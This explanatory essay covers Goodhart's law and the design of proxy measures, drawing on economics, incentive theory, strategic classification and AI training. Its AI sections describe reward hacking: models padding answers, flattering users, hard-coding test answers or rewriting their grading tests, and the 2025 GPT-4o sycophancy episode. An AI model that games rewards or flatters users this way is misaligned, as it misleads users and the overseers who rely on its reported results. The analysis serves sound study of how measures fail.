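# Designing proxy measures that hold up when they are optimised

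## What a proxy is and how optimisation changes it

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Exam marks stand in for learning, and a numerical score can stand in for the quality of a chatbot's answer. A proxy may track what people care about well for years while nobody acts on the proxy, then stop once somebody gains by raising it. Economists and computer scientists usually call this problem Goodhart's law.

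In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, if their pupils did well in the district exams. The schools were chosen at random from a group of 100, so Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, could compare them with the other 50. By the second year the prize schools scored 0.215 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes. (A tenth of a standard deviation moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two-thirds of that gain came from more pupils sitting the exam. In most subjects the formula gave an absent pupil 15 marks out of 100, less than the 25 or so that blind guessing would earn, so a school could raise its average by getting more pupils to sit the exam.

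Marks on the exam rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also set a separate exam, with no prizes attached and mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, and the difference there was close to zero. Teachers in the prize schools missed work as often as other teachers. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference. The prize schools did hold more exam-preparation sessions. A year after the prizes stopped, their advantage on the formula had disappeared.

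The gap between the trial's two exams is not statistically significant, so the pupils may have learned a little more than the second exam showed. Glewwe and colleagues also cite a trial in India where similar payments raised marks on unfamiliar questions and in subjects that carried no reward. In a Kentucky scheme they cite, scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test and by much less on another test. Paying for a score does not always make it a worse measure. That depends largely on what can raise the score besides the thing it is meant to measure.

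Four terms describe the Kenyan case and all the later ones. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, which in this case was for children to learn. The exam formula was the *proxy*. It became a *target* when the charity began rewarding people for raising it. The teachers were the *optimisers*, a term for any person, organisation or algorithm that changes its behaviour to raise a score.

### Goodhart's sentence and Campbell's

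In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up cash and bank deposits) that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. Britain had overhauled its monetary controls in 1971, and the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart called the results troublesome and at times unhappy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). By 1975 many of the relations had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his as the first to refer to Goodhart's law.

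In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the law's origin, Goodhart calls the sentence a throwaway line based on limited observation. He also grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened some of these relations anyway. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that the psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion before Goodhart and independently of him. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). His law states that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social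 processes it is intended to monitor". The second part goes further than Goodhart's sentence because it covers damage to the world as well as to the measure. In one of Campbell's examples, police forces were under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell also thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but became poor ones once teaching was aimed at the test score.

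These regularities are genuine rather than flukes, as Steele (1999) insists in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, but they depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A correlation depends on the distribution of behaviour as well as on the two quantities, because the analyst measures how the proxy and the true objective move together across the things people happen to be doing at the time. An optimiser replaces that behaviour with other behaviour, chosen because it scores well on the proxy. Even a correlation measured without error therefore gives no definite information about the new behaviour.

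Suppose a pupil's mark is the sum of learning, which has a variance of 1, and coaching, which varies independently of it. While teachers coach little, the variance of coaching is 0.1, and marks correlate with learning at 0.95. If prizes then lead some teachers to coach hard and others not at all, the variance of coaching rises to 4 and the correlation falls to 0.45, although the exam and the marking have not changed. If instead every teacher adds the same amount of coaching, the correlation stays at 0.95, but every mark rises without any extra learning. A designer who watches only the correlation would miss this second failure.

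### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which optimising a proxy can go wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It builds on Scott Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each one with an example about height and skill at basketball. A real case often involves more than one, but the distinctions are useful because the remedies differ.

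*Regressional* failure occurs when a proxy score combines true value with random error, so selecting high scores also selects high errors. Suppose the true value V and the error E are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy is U = V + E. If an option scores 4, the expected values of V and E are both 2, because they have the same distribution and equal weight in the sum. The option is probably good, but its expected true value is only half its score. More generally, if the error has variance s², the best estimate of V is U / (1 + s²).

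This problem is manageable because an option that scores 4 still has a higher expected true value than one that scores 3. The right choice is still the option with the highest score, but the designer should expect less from it than the score suggests. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as the easiest of the four to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. A more accurate proxy narrows the gap between the score and the expected true value, though no inexact proxy removes it. This reasoning depends on extreme errors being as rare as they are in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, the very highest scores can go with *lower* true values.

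*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation produces cases outside the range in which the proxy has been checked. Height correlates with basketball skill over the ordinary range, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure. The designer may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line when the true relationship curves outside the observed range. Or a different rule may apply outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

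Garrabrant gives a geometric version that shows why moderate optimisation can help where strong optimisation does not. In this example, options plotted by proxy score and true value form a correlated, bell-shaped cloud centred on zero, but only those inside a large circle around the centre are possible. Someone who draws a few options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score will usually get a high true value too. With enough draws, though, the winner ends up at the far edge of the circle in the proxy's direction, where the true value is exactly average, because the boundary now determines the outcome instead of the correlation. *Embedded Agency* adds that this change can come suddenly as a system grows more powerful, which makes it harder to foresee than plain noise.

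In the *causal* case, the optimiser raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the true objective. Garrabrant's example is somebody who wants to be taller, sees that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball. Similarly, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises them without improving what pupils have learned. Unlike the other three mechanisms, this one disappears if the optimiser only selects among existing cases and never intervenes on them. A coach who recruits tall players will get somewhat better ones, but giving players thick-soled shoes will not improve them. The problem can arise even when the optimiser starts with a good model. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an accurate model of wind speed will mislead a builder who puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind.

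*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with aims of its own. Would-be professionals lie about their height, for example. In a story about colonial India whose truth Manheim and Garrabrant leave open, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the simplest form of adversarial failure, the agent finds a cause of the score that the designer had overlooked, or that had never varied before, and starts to change it. Something close to this happened in Kenya, where the share of pupils sitting the exam had been the same in both groups of schools until the prizes gave one group of teachers a reason to raise it. The charity itself had added the penalty for absence so that teachers would not push weak pupils out.

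Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original law, and he says in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that little is known about how to prevent it. Keeping the proxy secret may work against ordinary people, but he doubts it would work against an opponent much smarter than the designer.

### The terms for a learning algorithm

When the optimiser is an algorithm, "behaviour" means a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word, so the policy gives a probability to every possible answer. A *reward* is a number that the training algorithm receives for what the policy did, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase its reward. The *base policy* is the behaviour in place when the designer built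 or checked the proxy, before any optimisation for it. In the Kenyan case, it would be the way teachers taught in 1997.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a neural network to score the preferred one higher. The network is called a *reward model*, and its score is a proxy for what people would say on reflection. The proxy can fail in any of the four ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long, the reward model may learn to score length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

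*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy while the true objective falls or is ignored. Some theorists use a stricter definition that requires the true objective to fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, follows some of them. Under the stricter definition, what the Kenyan teachers did would not count as reward hacking, because the trial found no harm to broader learning.

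One more quantity recurs, a measure of how far training has moved a policy from where it began. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions. Take an answer that the new policy produces, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and take the natural logarithm. The average of that number over all the answers the new policy gives is the KL divergence, in units called nats:

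KL(new ‖ base) = average, over answers y from the new policy, of ln [ new(y) / base(y) ]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If a model ends up giving only a kind of answer that it used to give one time in a thousand, and the relative frequencies of those answers stay the same, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. In the regressional example, a score above 4 turns up about once in 430 draws, so a policy that keeps only such options has a divergence of about 6 nats. The divergence measures only how far a policy has moved from the base, so one that has become excellent and one that has become useless can have the same divergence.

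This matters for current language models because their developers train them on scores from reward models, other AI models acting as judges, or automatic checkers such as tests that code must pass. Wang and colleagues trace padded answers, flattery and made-up reasoning to the gap between these scores and what people wanted. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial failure aside on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but the 2026 survey includes models that rewrite the tests meant to grade them.

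## Testing whether a good predictor will make a good target

Correlation with the true objective is a reasonable test for a forecast, but designers who use it to choose a target can end up with the worse of two measures. A correlation reflects everything that moved the two quantities in the past, whereas a reward works only through what people can change. Designers still usually judge a candidate proxy by how closely it has tracked the true objective. Sloof and van Praag (2014) note in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* that companies often choose performance measures for their correlation with the value of the company, and some theorists build correlation under the base policy into the definition of a proxy.

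The economist George Baker judged a measure by whether the actions that raise it also raise value, instead of by correlation. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters. *Distortion* is the mismatch between effort's effect on the measure and its effect on value. *Risk* is the variation in the measure that the worker cannot control.

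### A measure that predicts well and buys nothing

Suppose a manager can put effort into two activities, a₁ and a₂, and the company's value is y = a₁ + s. The shock s is something like the business cycle, which no manager controls. The company could pay for either of two measures:

Measure A = a₂ + s

Measure B = a₁ + e

Here e is luck unrelated to s. In the records from before the company paid for either measure, each kind of effort has a variance of 1 across managers, s and e each have a variance of 9, and all four are independent.

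Value and measure A each have a variance of 10. They share the 9 that comes from s, so their correlation is 0.9. Value and measure B share only a₁, so their correlation is 0.1. A is therefore the better predictor of which divisions will do well.

Paying for A is still useless, because a manager cannot change s and can raise A only by doing more a₂, which adds nothing to value. The company would also pay large bonuses in booms and small ones in slumps, and get nothing for either. If it pays for B instead, managers do more a₁, and each extra unit raises value by one unit.

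Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a likely example of such a pair: a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run, even if the two measures have moved closely together.

If the company could observe the shock s and subtract it, the correlation with value would drop to zero for A and rise to 0.32 for B, which would put the two measures in the right order. But this removes only one common cause. If hard-working managers tend to do more of both activities, A will still correlate with value after the correction, even though a₂ adds no value.

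### The best strength for an incentive

Baker's two parameters lead to a formula for how strongly to reward a measure. Let f list how much one unit of each action adds to value, and let g list how much it adds to the measure. The worker gets a fixed salary plus b times the measure. Effort a₁ on the first action costs the worker a₁²/2, and effort a₂ on the second costs a₂²/2. A small increase in a₁ then earns b·g₁ per unit and costs a₁ per unit, so the worker stops at a₁ = b·g₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = b·g₂.

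The value produced is b(f·g), where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and the effort costs b²|g|²/2, where |g| is the length of g. A worker who dislikes risk also needs compensation of rb²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure and r is the strength of the dislike. Choosing b to maximise value minus both costs gives the formula that Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use, following Baker:

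b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²) = |f| |g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

The angle θ between f and g represents distortion. At 0° the measure rewards actions in exact proportion to the value they create, and at 90° it rewards only actions that create no value. Measures A and B have the same noise and the same length of g, so the difference between them comes entirely from the angle.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
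| Correlation with value in past records | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Angle θ | 90° | 0° |
| Best bonus rate if the manager is indifferent to risk | 0 | 1 |
| Best bonus rate if r = 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Value added at those two rates | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0.53 |

Noise lowers the best bonus rate, while distortion makes the bonus less valuable at any rate. If the worker is indifferent to risk and the company sets the bonus rate b at its best value, the company gets a share cos²θ of the surplus that perfect incentives would produce. At 45°, half of that surplus is lost. Gibbons gives two simple cases where θ is 45°. In the first, value is a₁ + a₂ and the measure records only a₁, so half of the useful work goes unrewarded. In the second, value is a₁ and the measure is a₁ + a₂, so half of the effort the company pays for is wasted, and the best bonus rate falls to one half.

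The length of g also matters, but only for setting the bonus rate. If every action moves the measure ten times as much as it moves value, a rate of one tenth corrects for that completely, though no rate can correct for a bad angle.

Baker had made a related argument in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), about an activity that is valuable only on some occasions, which the worker can identify but the employer cannot. As Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an imperfect measure leads the worker to put effort into the wrong occasions, so the best incentive is weaker than standard theory would suggest. Suppose sales visits win lasting business only with new customers, but the software counts only visits to existing customers because it doesn't recognise other addresses. The count may track sales well from month to month,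 but paying for counted visits would lead the salesperson to visit existing customers instead of new ones.

The formula makes two simplifications. It treats f and g as constant, although in extremal failure the effect of an action changes as people push it further. It also gives each activity its own separate cost.

### When one task takes effort from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom drop the assumption of separate costs. In the main version of their model, the worker's cost depends only on total attention across tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. They show that the best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when a good objective measure of one task exists and workers respond strongly to pay.

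Suppose a teacher willingly prepares lessons for ten hours a week and does not mind how the hours are divided. On a fixed salary, the teacher does what the school asks and spends five hours on test practice and five on discussion. If pupils need both, so that the benefit is the product of the two, the benefit is 25. The school then adds a small bonus for test marks. An hour of practice becomes worth slightly more to the teacher than an hour of discussion, so the teacher spends all ten hours on practice and the benefit falls to zero. If extra hours of practice did not make discussion more burdensome to prepare, the same bonus would not have reduced the discussion hours.

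Opponents of test-based pay were already making this argument when Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, and the model supports it only when the model's assumptions hold. The Kenyan prize schools held more exam-preparation sessions, but the trial found no loss of other learning, so the sessions may have added to other teaching rather than replaced it. A narrow job can also leave workers few other tasks to neglect. Gibbons cites a firm that fits car windscreens, where a move from salaries to piece rates raised output, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted workers who did well under it. He doubts that many jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor.

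Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general rule that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities competing with it get harder to measure. A designer who checks only the candidate measure's accuracy will miss this problem, because it lies in tasks the measure doesn't cover. Their remedies mostly leave the measure unchanged. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and tie pay strongly to results only in the first. The employer can also reduce the rewards for competing tasks instead of increasing the reward for the neglected one.

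### Gaming and improvement

The entries in f and g are causal quantities. The first entry in f is how much value would change if the worker did more a₁, which it may not be possible to learn from past records. For example, if conscientious teachers both drill and inspire their pupils, drilling will correlate with learning even where it contributes nothing.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) puts this point in causal terms. Strategic classification studies rules that score people who know the rule and adapt to it. The paper defines the *improvement* a rule produces as the average true outcome after people respond to it, minus the average before. The rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Informally, gaming changes only the prediction, while improvement also changes the outcome.

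In the paper's running example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers. If skilled people merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make the applicants any better. The company's existing data could look the same in both cases.

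Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still improve the outcome, so rewarding only causes is a stricter precaution than necessary. An exam mark is an effect of learning, but rewarding marks can increase learning if studying is the easiest way to get a higher one. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a cause X raises the outcome Y, which in turn raises a symptom Z, and the rule rewards only Z. People can also raise Z directly. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people raise both and the outcome improves. But if the two efforts interfere with each other, people cut back on X to work on Z, and the outcome gets worse under the same rule. The designer therefore needs to know which changes people find easy as well as what causes what.

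Their main theorem is that designing for improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure could take any data set, along with how hard each feature is to change, and either return a rule that produces improvement or report that no such rule exists. We could then use it on two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, such as contributions and skill. We would specify that people can change their contributions freely and nothing else, and ask for a rule that improves skill. If the procedure returns a rule, contributions cause skill; otherwise, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair would give the direction of every causal arrow, which is not possible in general from observational data.

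The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. The theorem rules out a reliable method that skips the causal work. Miller and colleagues say their results "are not hardness results per se", because a designer is still free to do that work, for instance by experiment.

### What causal features buy

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a designer's rule can be if it uses only causes of the outcome. In their example a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. They suppose that income affects repayment directly, while education only predicts it, because both depend on an unobserved social background.

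They prove that, under certain conditions, a rule based only on causal features makes no errors once applicants have adapted. For some incomes, repayment depends on the unobserved background, so the bank cannot tell who will repay. The bank sets the threshold above that whole range. At first this turns away some people who would have repaid. But if every applicant in the uncertain range can raise their income past the threshold, they all do so and will then repay. Anyone still below the threshold would have defaulted. The result also holds if applicants are willing to make more effort than the bank expected, whereas under a rule that counts education, they can put that extra effort into credentials that don't make them more likely to repay.

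The conditions are demanding. The outcome must follow exactly from the causal features and the background, more of a feature must never hurt, the uncertain range must be narrow enough to cross, and applicants must have the means to cross it. Without these conditions, Góis and colleagues find that dropping the non-causal features protects the rule against changes in behaviour but discards information that helps prediction. Their experiments use synthetic data, so it remains unclear how often a real bank would gain from dropping those features.

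### Learning from the way people respond

All of this requires the designer to know the causes in advance. But Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, argue that people's attempts to raise their scores can reveal the causes. Suppose past records show that success at university is correlated with both high school grades and the make of car the applicant's parents drive to the visit day. If admissions officers put weight on the car, families will rent expensive cars, the link between cars and later success will weaken, and the next revision of the formula will give cars less weight. If the officers put weight on grades, applicants will study and do better at university, so the new records will support keeping that weight.

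In their model, each person sees the current formula and changes the one feature that raises their score most for the effort. The designer periodically refits the formula to all the data so far by ordinary least squares. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimate of a feature's effect approaches the true value as more people change that feature, and that, given a suitable rule for choosing between formulas that fit equally well, people eventually change every feature. People only want higher scores, but their changes test the formula as a series of experiments would.

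The method works only for genuine changes. A pupil who cheats in an exam raises the mark without learning anything, so cheating would make even a causal feature look useless. Changing one feature must also leave the others unchanged. For most designers, the hardest requirement is eventually observing the true outcome. A university finds out who graduates, but a developer training a chatbot may never learn whether a piece of advice was good.

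When the true outcome becomes visible, a designer can also check a measure after starting to reward it. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, examine how the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal changes when the measure comes into use. A fall in the correlation is evidence of distortion. They applied the test to agencies running a US federal job-training programme, and Sloof and van Praag describe the results as weak support for distortion.

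Sloof and van Praag applied the same test to Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital a company uses. Many American companies adopted it for executive bonuses in the mid-1990s because they believed it had little distortion. Sloof and van Praag compared these companies with similar ones that had not adopted it, because a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. A company is most likely to adopt a measure just after the measure has tracked its value unusually well, so the correlation would then fall even without gaming. They concluded that executives could and did game the measure, but that it may still be less distorted than the alternatives.

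As with the coached pupils, the correlation falls only when people game the measure unevenly, which makes the score less informative about each person. If the company pays for measure A and every manager adds the same amount of a₂, the test doesn't detect it, although the whole bonus is wasted. A designer therefore has to compare the average level of the true outcome before and after the reward is introduced, preferably against a group that gets no reward.

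### OpenAI and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing whatever they proposed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

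The rating is useful as a predictor. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. To apply Baker's test, we ask what a model can do to get more thumbs-up. It can give more accurate and useful answers, which helps users, or it can agree with them and praise them, which often does not. Both raise the rating, and the model can agree with users in almost any conversation, even when it does not know the right answer. Sloof and van Praag describe the same weakness in using client satisfaction to measure the performance of sales staff, who can raise it by selling too cheaply or giving products away.

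The ratings were not the model's only reward. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives 1 point for a unit of accuracy and takes away 0.2 for a unit of flattery, while the ratings give 0.5 for each. If the ratings have 0.3 times the weight of the main signal, flattery still loses 0.05 points and accuracy gains 1.15, so the ratings have helped. Once their relative weight passes 0.4, flattery gains points too. The ratings are equally distorted in both cases, and whether they do harm depends on what else the model is rewarded for. Kaarbøe and Olsen similarly find that a distorted bonus can be better than an undistorted one if workers' concern for their careers pulls them in another direction and the bonus offsets that pull.

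OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. A trial that records whether users like a model is distorted in much the same way as thumbs-up ratings, so it could not provide an independent check.

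The episode does not show how much harm the ratings did on their own, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. OpenAI said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to train otherwise identical models with and without the ratings.

### Questions for a candidate measure

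Suppose a developer is thinking of rewarding a coding model for each automatic test that its program passes. A high pass rate has gone with good software in the past. Before making it a target, the developer should ask:

- What could the optimiser do to raise the measure? The model could fix the fault, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or, as in cases that Wang and colleagues survey, rewrite the tests. A list like this is never complete, so it is worth having people who did not design the measure try to beat it.
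- What does each of those actions do to the true objective? Past pass rates cannot answer this if earlier programmers never tried the second and third. The developer has to bring about each action on purpose and have someone inspect the software that results.
- Which action is cheapest for this optimiser, and will it stay cheapest? Fixing the fault may be the easiest route on simple problems and the hardest on difficult ones. A more capable model may also find shortcuts that were out of reach for the model on which the developer checked the measure.
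- Which valuable work does the measure leave out, and does that work compete for the same effort? Readable code passes no extra tests. If the model has a limited amount of computation for each task, the reward may draw it away from readability.
- Is the measure already a target? Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to a test that carries no bonus, because good marks can bring a later pay rise or a better class. In the same way, a developer who keeps whichever version of a model passes the most tests is already selecting for the pass rate, even if the training algorithm never receives it as a reward.
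- What would the developer see if the reward bought the wrong actions? The pass rate would rise either way. Only a measure that the cheap actions cannot move, such as a reviewer's attempt to use the software on new inputs, would tell the two apart.

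## Setting how much weight a manipulable measure gets

People can game most measures with some effort or expense, so a designer who has chosen a measure must still decide how much weight to give it. A bank may learn something from credit scores about who will repay, even if it knows that some applicants open and close accounts to improve theirs. Baker's formula sets the weight for an employer who is paying for effort, but the bank wants to judge each applicant accurately. For that purpose, Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend giving the scores less weight than the bank's own data will seem to justify.

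### A score that mixes two traits

In their model, each person has two traits. The designer wants to know the *natural action*, η, which is what the person would do if nothing depended on it. *Gaming ability*, γ, is how far the person shifts their behaviour when a reward depends on it. In college admissions, η might be a student's preparation at school, and γ the skill and tutoring the student can use to study for the test.

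The designer sees only a single number x, such as the test score, and gives each person an allocation y, such as a scholarship or a place in a ranking:

y = b·x + b₀

Here b is the weight on the score, and the designer sets the constant b₀ so that allocations are right on average. Everybody wants a higher y. Pushing x above its natural level costs a person (x − η)² / (2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate for people in general. One more unit of x brings in b and costs (x − η)/(mγ), so the person stops at

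x = η + m·b·γ

If b is zero, each person's score x equals their natural action η, but the designer does not use the score. As b rises, differences in gaming ability account for more of the differences in scores, and the designer cannot tell a well-prepared student from a well-coached one. As with the coached pupils, only *differences* in gaming cause this problem, because the designer can subtract any uniform inflation through b₀.

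The designer's loss is the average squared gap between y and η, and it has two parts:

loss = lost information + misallocation

Lost information is the error in the best linear estimate of η from the scores. Misallocation is the average squared gap between that estimate and what the designer gives people.

### The naive, fixed-point and committed rules

Suppose the two traits are independent, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. Apart from constants, the allocation then misses the natural action by b²γ − (1 − b)η, so

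loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the loss from giving real differences between people too little weight. The second is the effect of gaming on the decision. It grows with the fourth power of b because a higher weight encourages more gaming and also gives that gaming more influence.

A *naive* designer collects data before anyone has a reason to game the measure, finds that x matches η perfectly, and sets b to 1. People then start gaming the measure, and the loss is 1. The loss would be the same if the designer ignored the scores and gave everyone the average allocation.

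A designer who notices the gaming can collect new data and run the regression again. When people face a weight of b, the scores have a variance of 1 + b² and a covariance of 1 with η, so the regression coefficient is 1/(1 + b²). The *fixed-point rule* sets the weight equal to this coefficient. Solving b = 1/(1 + b²) gives a weight of about 0.68, with a loss of 0.32.

The *committed rule* is the weight that minimises the loss, allowing for people's response. The designer announces it in advance and sticks to it. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives 2b³ + b = 1, so b is about 0.59 and the loss is 0.29.

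| Rule | Weight b | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss | Weight from a regression on the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the scores | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Misallocation is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so a small change in the weight adds very little. Lost information, however, falls steadily as the weight comes down. Cutting the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point removes about 0.0064 of lost information and adds about 0.0004 of misallocation. Frankel and Kartik prove that a small cut helps at any fixed point with a positive weight, whatever the correlation between the two traits, and that the best weight overall is below all such fixed points.

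In this example, no longer being naive lowers the loss from 1 to 0.32, and commitment lowers it by only another 0.03. When the traits are independent, the best weight is at most about 21 percent below the fixed point, however easy gaming is.

Commitment can help much more if the traits are negatively correlated. Frankel and Kartik suggest online sellers as a likely case, since sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In some cases, as the correlation approaches −1, the fixed-point rule does barely better than ignoring the reviews, while the committed rule is almost perfectly accurate.

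### Keeping the commitment

Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their scores gives 0.74. This estimate is correct for their current behaviour, and if that behaviour stayed the same, moving to 0.74 would reduce the loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But people will respond to the higher weight too, and further rounds of refitting will bring the weight back to 0.68. To stay committed to 0.59, the designer has to pass up an apparent improvement every time new data come in.

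Refitting may not even reach the fixed point. Suppose m is 3, and the designer refits each time on the latest data alone. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, with losses of 5.2 and 0.76 respectively. Ignoring the scores would still give a loss of 1, while the committed weight, now one third, would give 0.56. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found the same kind of alternation in a simulation with three behaviours. Refitting on all past data did approach the best rule, but only after the designer had announced more than a thousand different rules. They chose this simulation to show how standard methods can fail, so it doesn't show how often those methods fail.

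Competition makes the commitment harder to keep. Students prepare for a test because colleges in general reward high scores. If one small college puts less weight on the test, students prepare just as much, and the college makes worse use of the same scores than its rivals do. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and suggest that admissions become less accurate as colleges compete more. A dominant search engine can keep the commitment more easily, because websites adjust their pages to its ranking in particular. In a competitive market, bringing the weight down would take government intervention or collusion.

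### When a lower weight does not help

The argument assumes that gaming destroys information, which is not always true. In Michael Spence's model of job-market signalling, more able people find it easier to raise their observable action. People of different ability therefore choose different levels of the action, so the designer can infer ability from it and a fixed-point rule is already fully accurate. Björkegren and colleagues point out that gaming can even improve predictions if the people the designer wants to select find it easiest.

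The problem also disappears in the main model when everyone is equally able to game the measure, but not if scores have a ceiling where everyone can bunch together. Frankel and Kartik show this with a yes-or-no measure. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and hold a certificate, and the rest can fake one, which reduces their payoff by 0.3. The designer wants to give 1 to the qualified applicants and 0 to the others.

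- The naive rule gives 1 to anyone with a certificate and 0 to anyone without. Everybody gets a certificate, and the loss is 0.5.
- At the fixed point, a certificate brings 0.5, because only half of the holders are qualified, and having none brings 0. Faking still pays, and the loss is 0.25.
- The committed rule gives 0.65 with a certificate and 0.35 without. The difference only just covers the cost of faking, so the unqualified gain nothing by it, and the loss falls to about 0.12.

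Under the committed rule every certificate is genuine, which is exactly when the designer will most want to start paying 1 for it.

The conclusion can also reverse if the effort is valuable. Frankel and Kartik treat every rise in the score as pure gaming. If a college cares about getting students to study, or a firm can sell the output it uses to judge its staff, the best weight is higher than it would be for accuracy alone and may exceed the fixed point. A government deciding who qualifies for aid has a reason to lower the weight, because its citizens waste effort on looking eligible. In the model, the burden of that effort rises with the square of the weight, so lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the burden by about a quarter.

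Finally, the designer may want to select for gaming ability, for example because students who are good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. When the traits are independent and m equals 1, the best weight rises above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the designer is trying to match. All of these results for the main model apply only to rules that are linear in the score.

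### Hiding or randomising the rule

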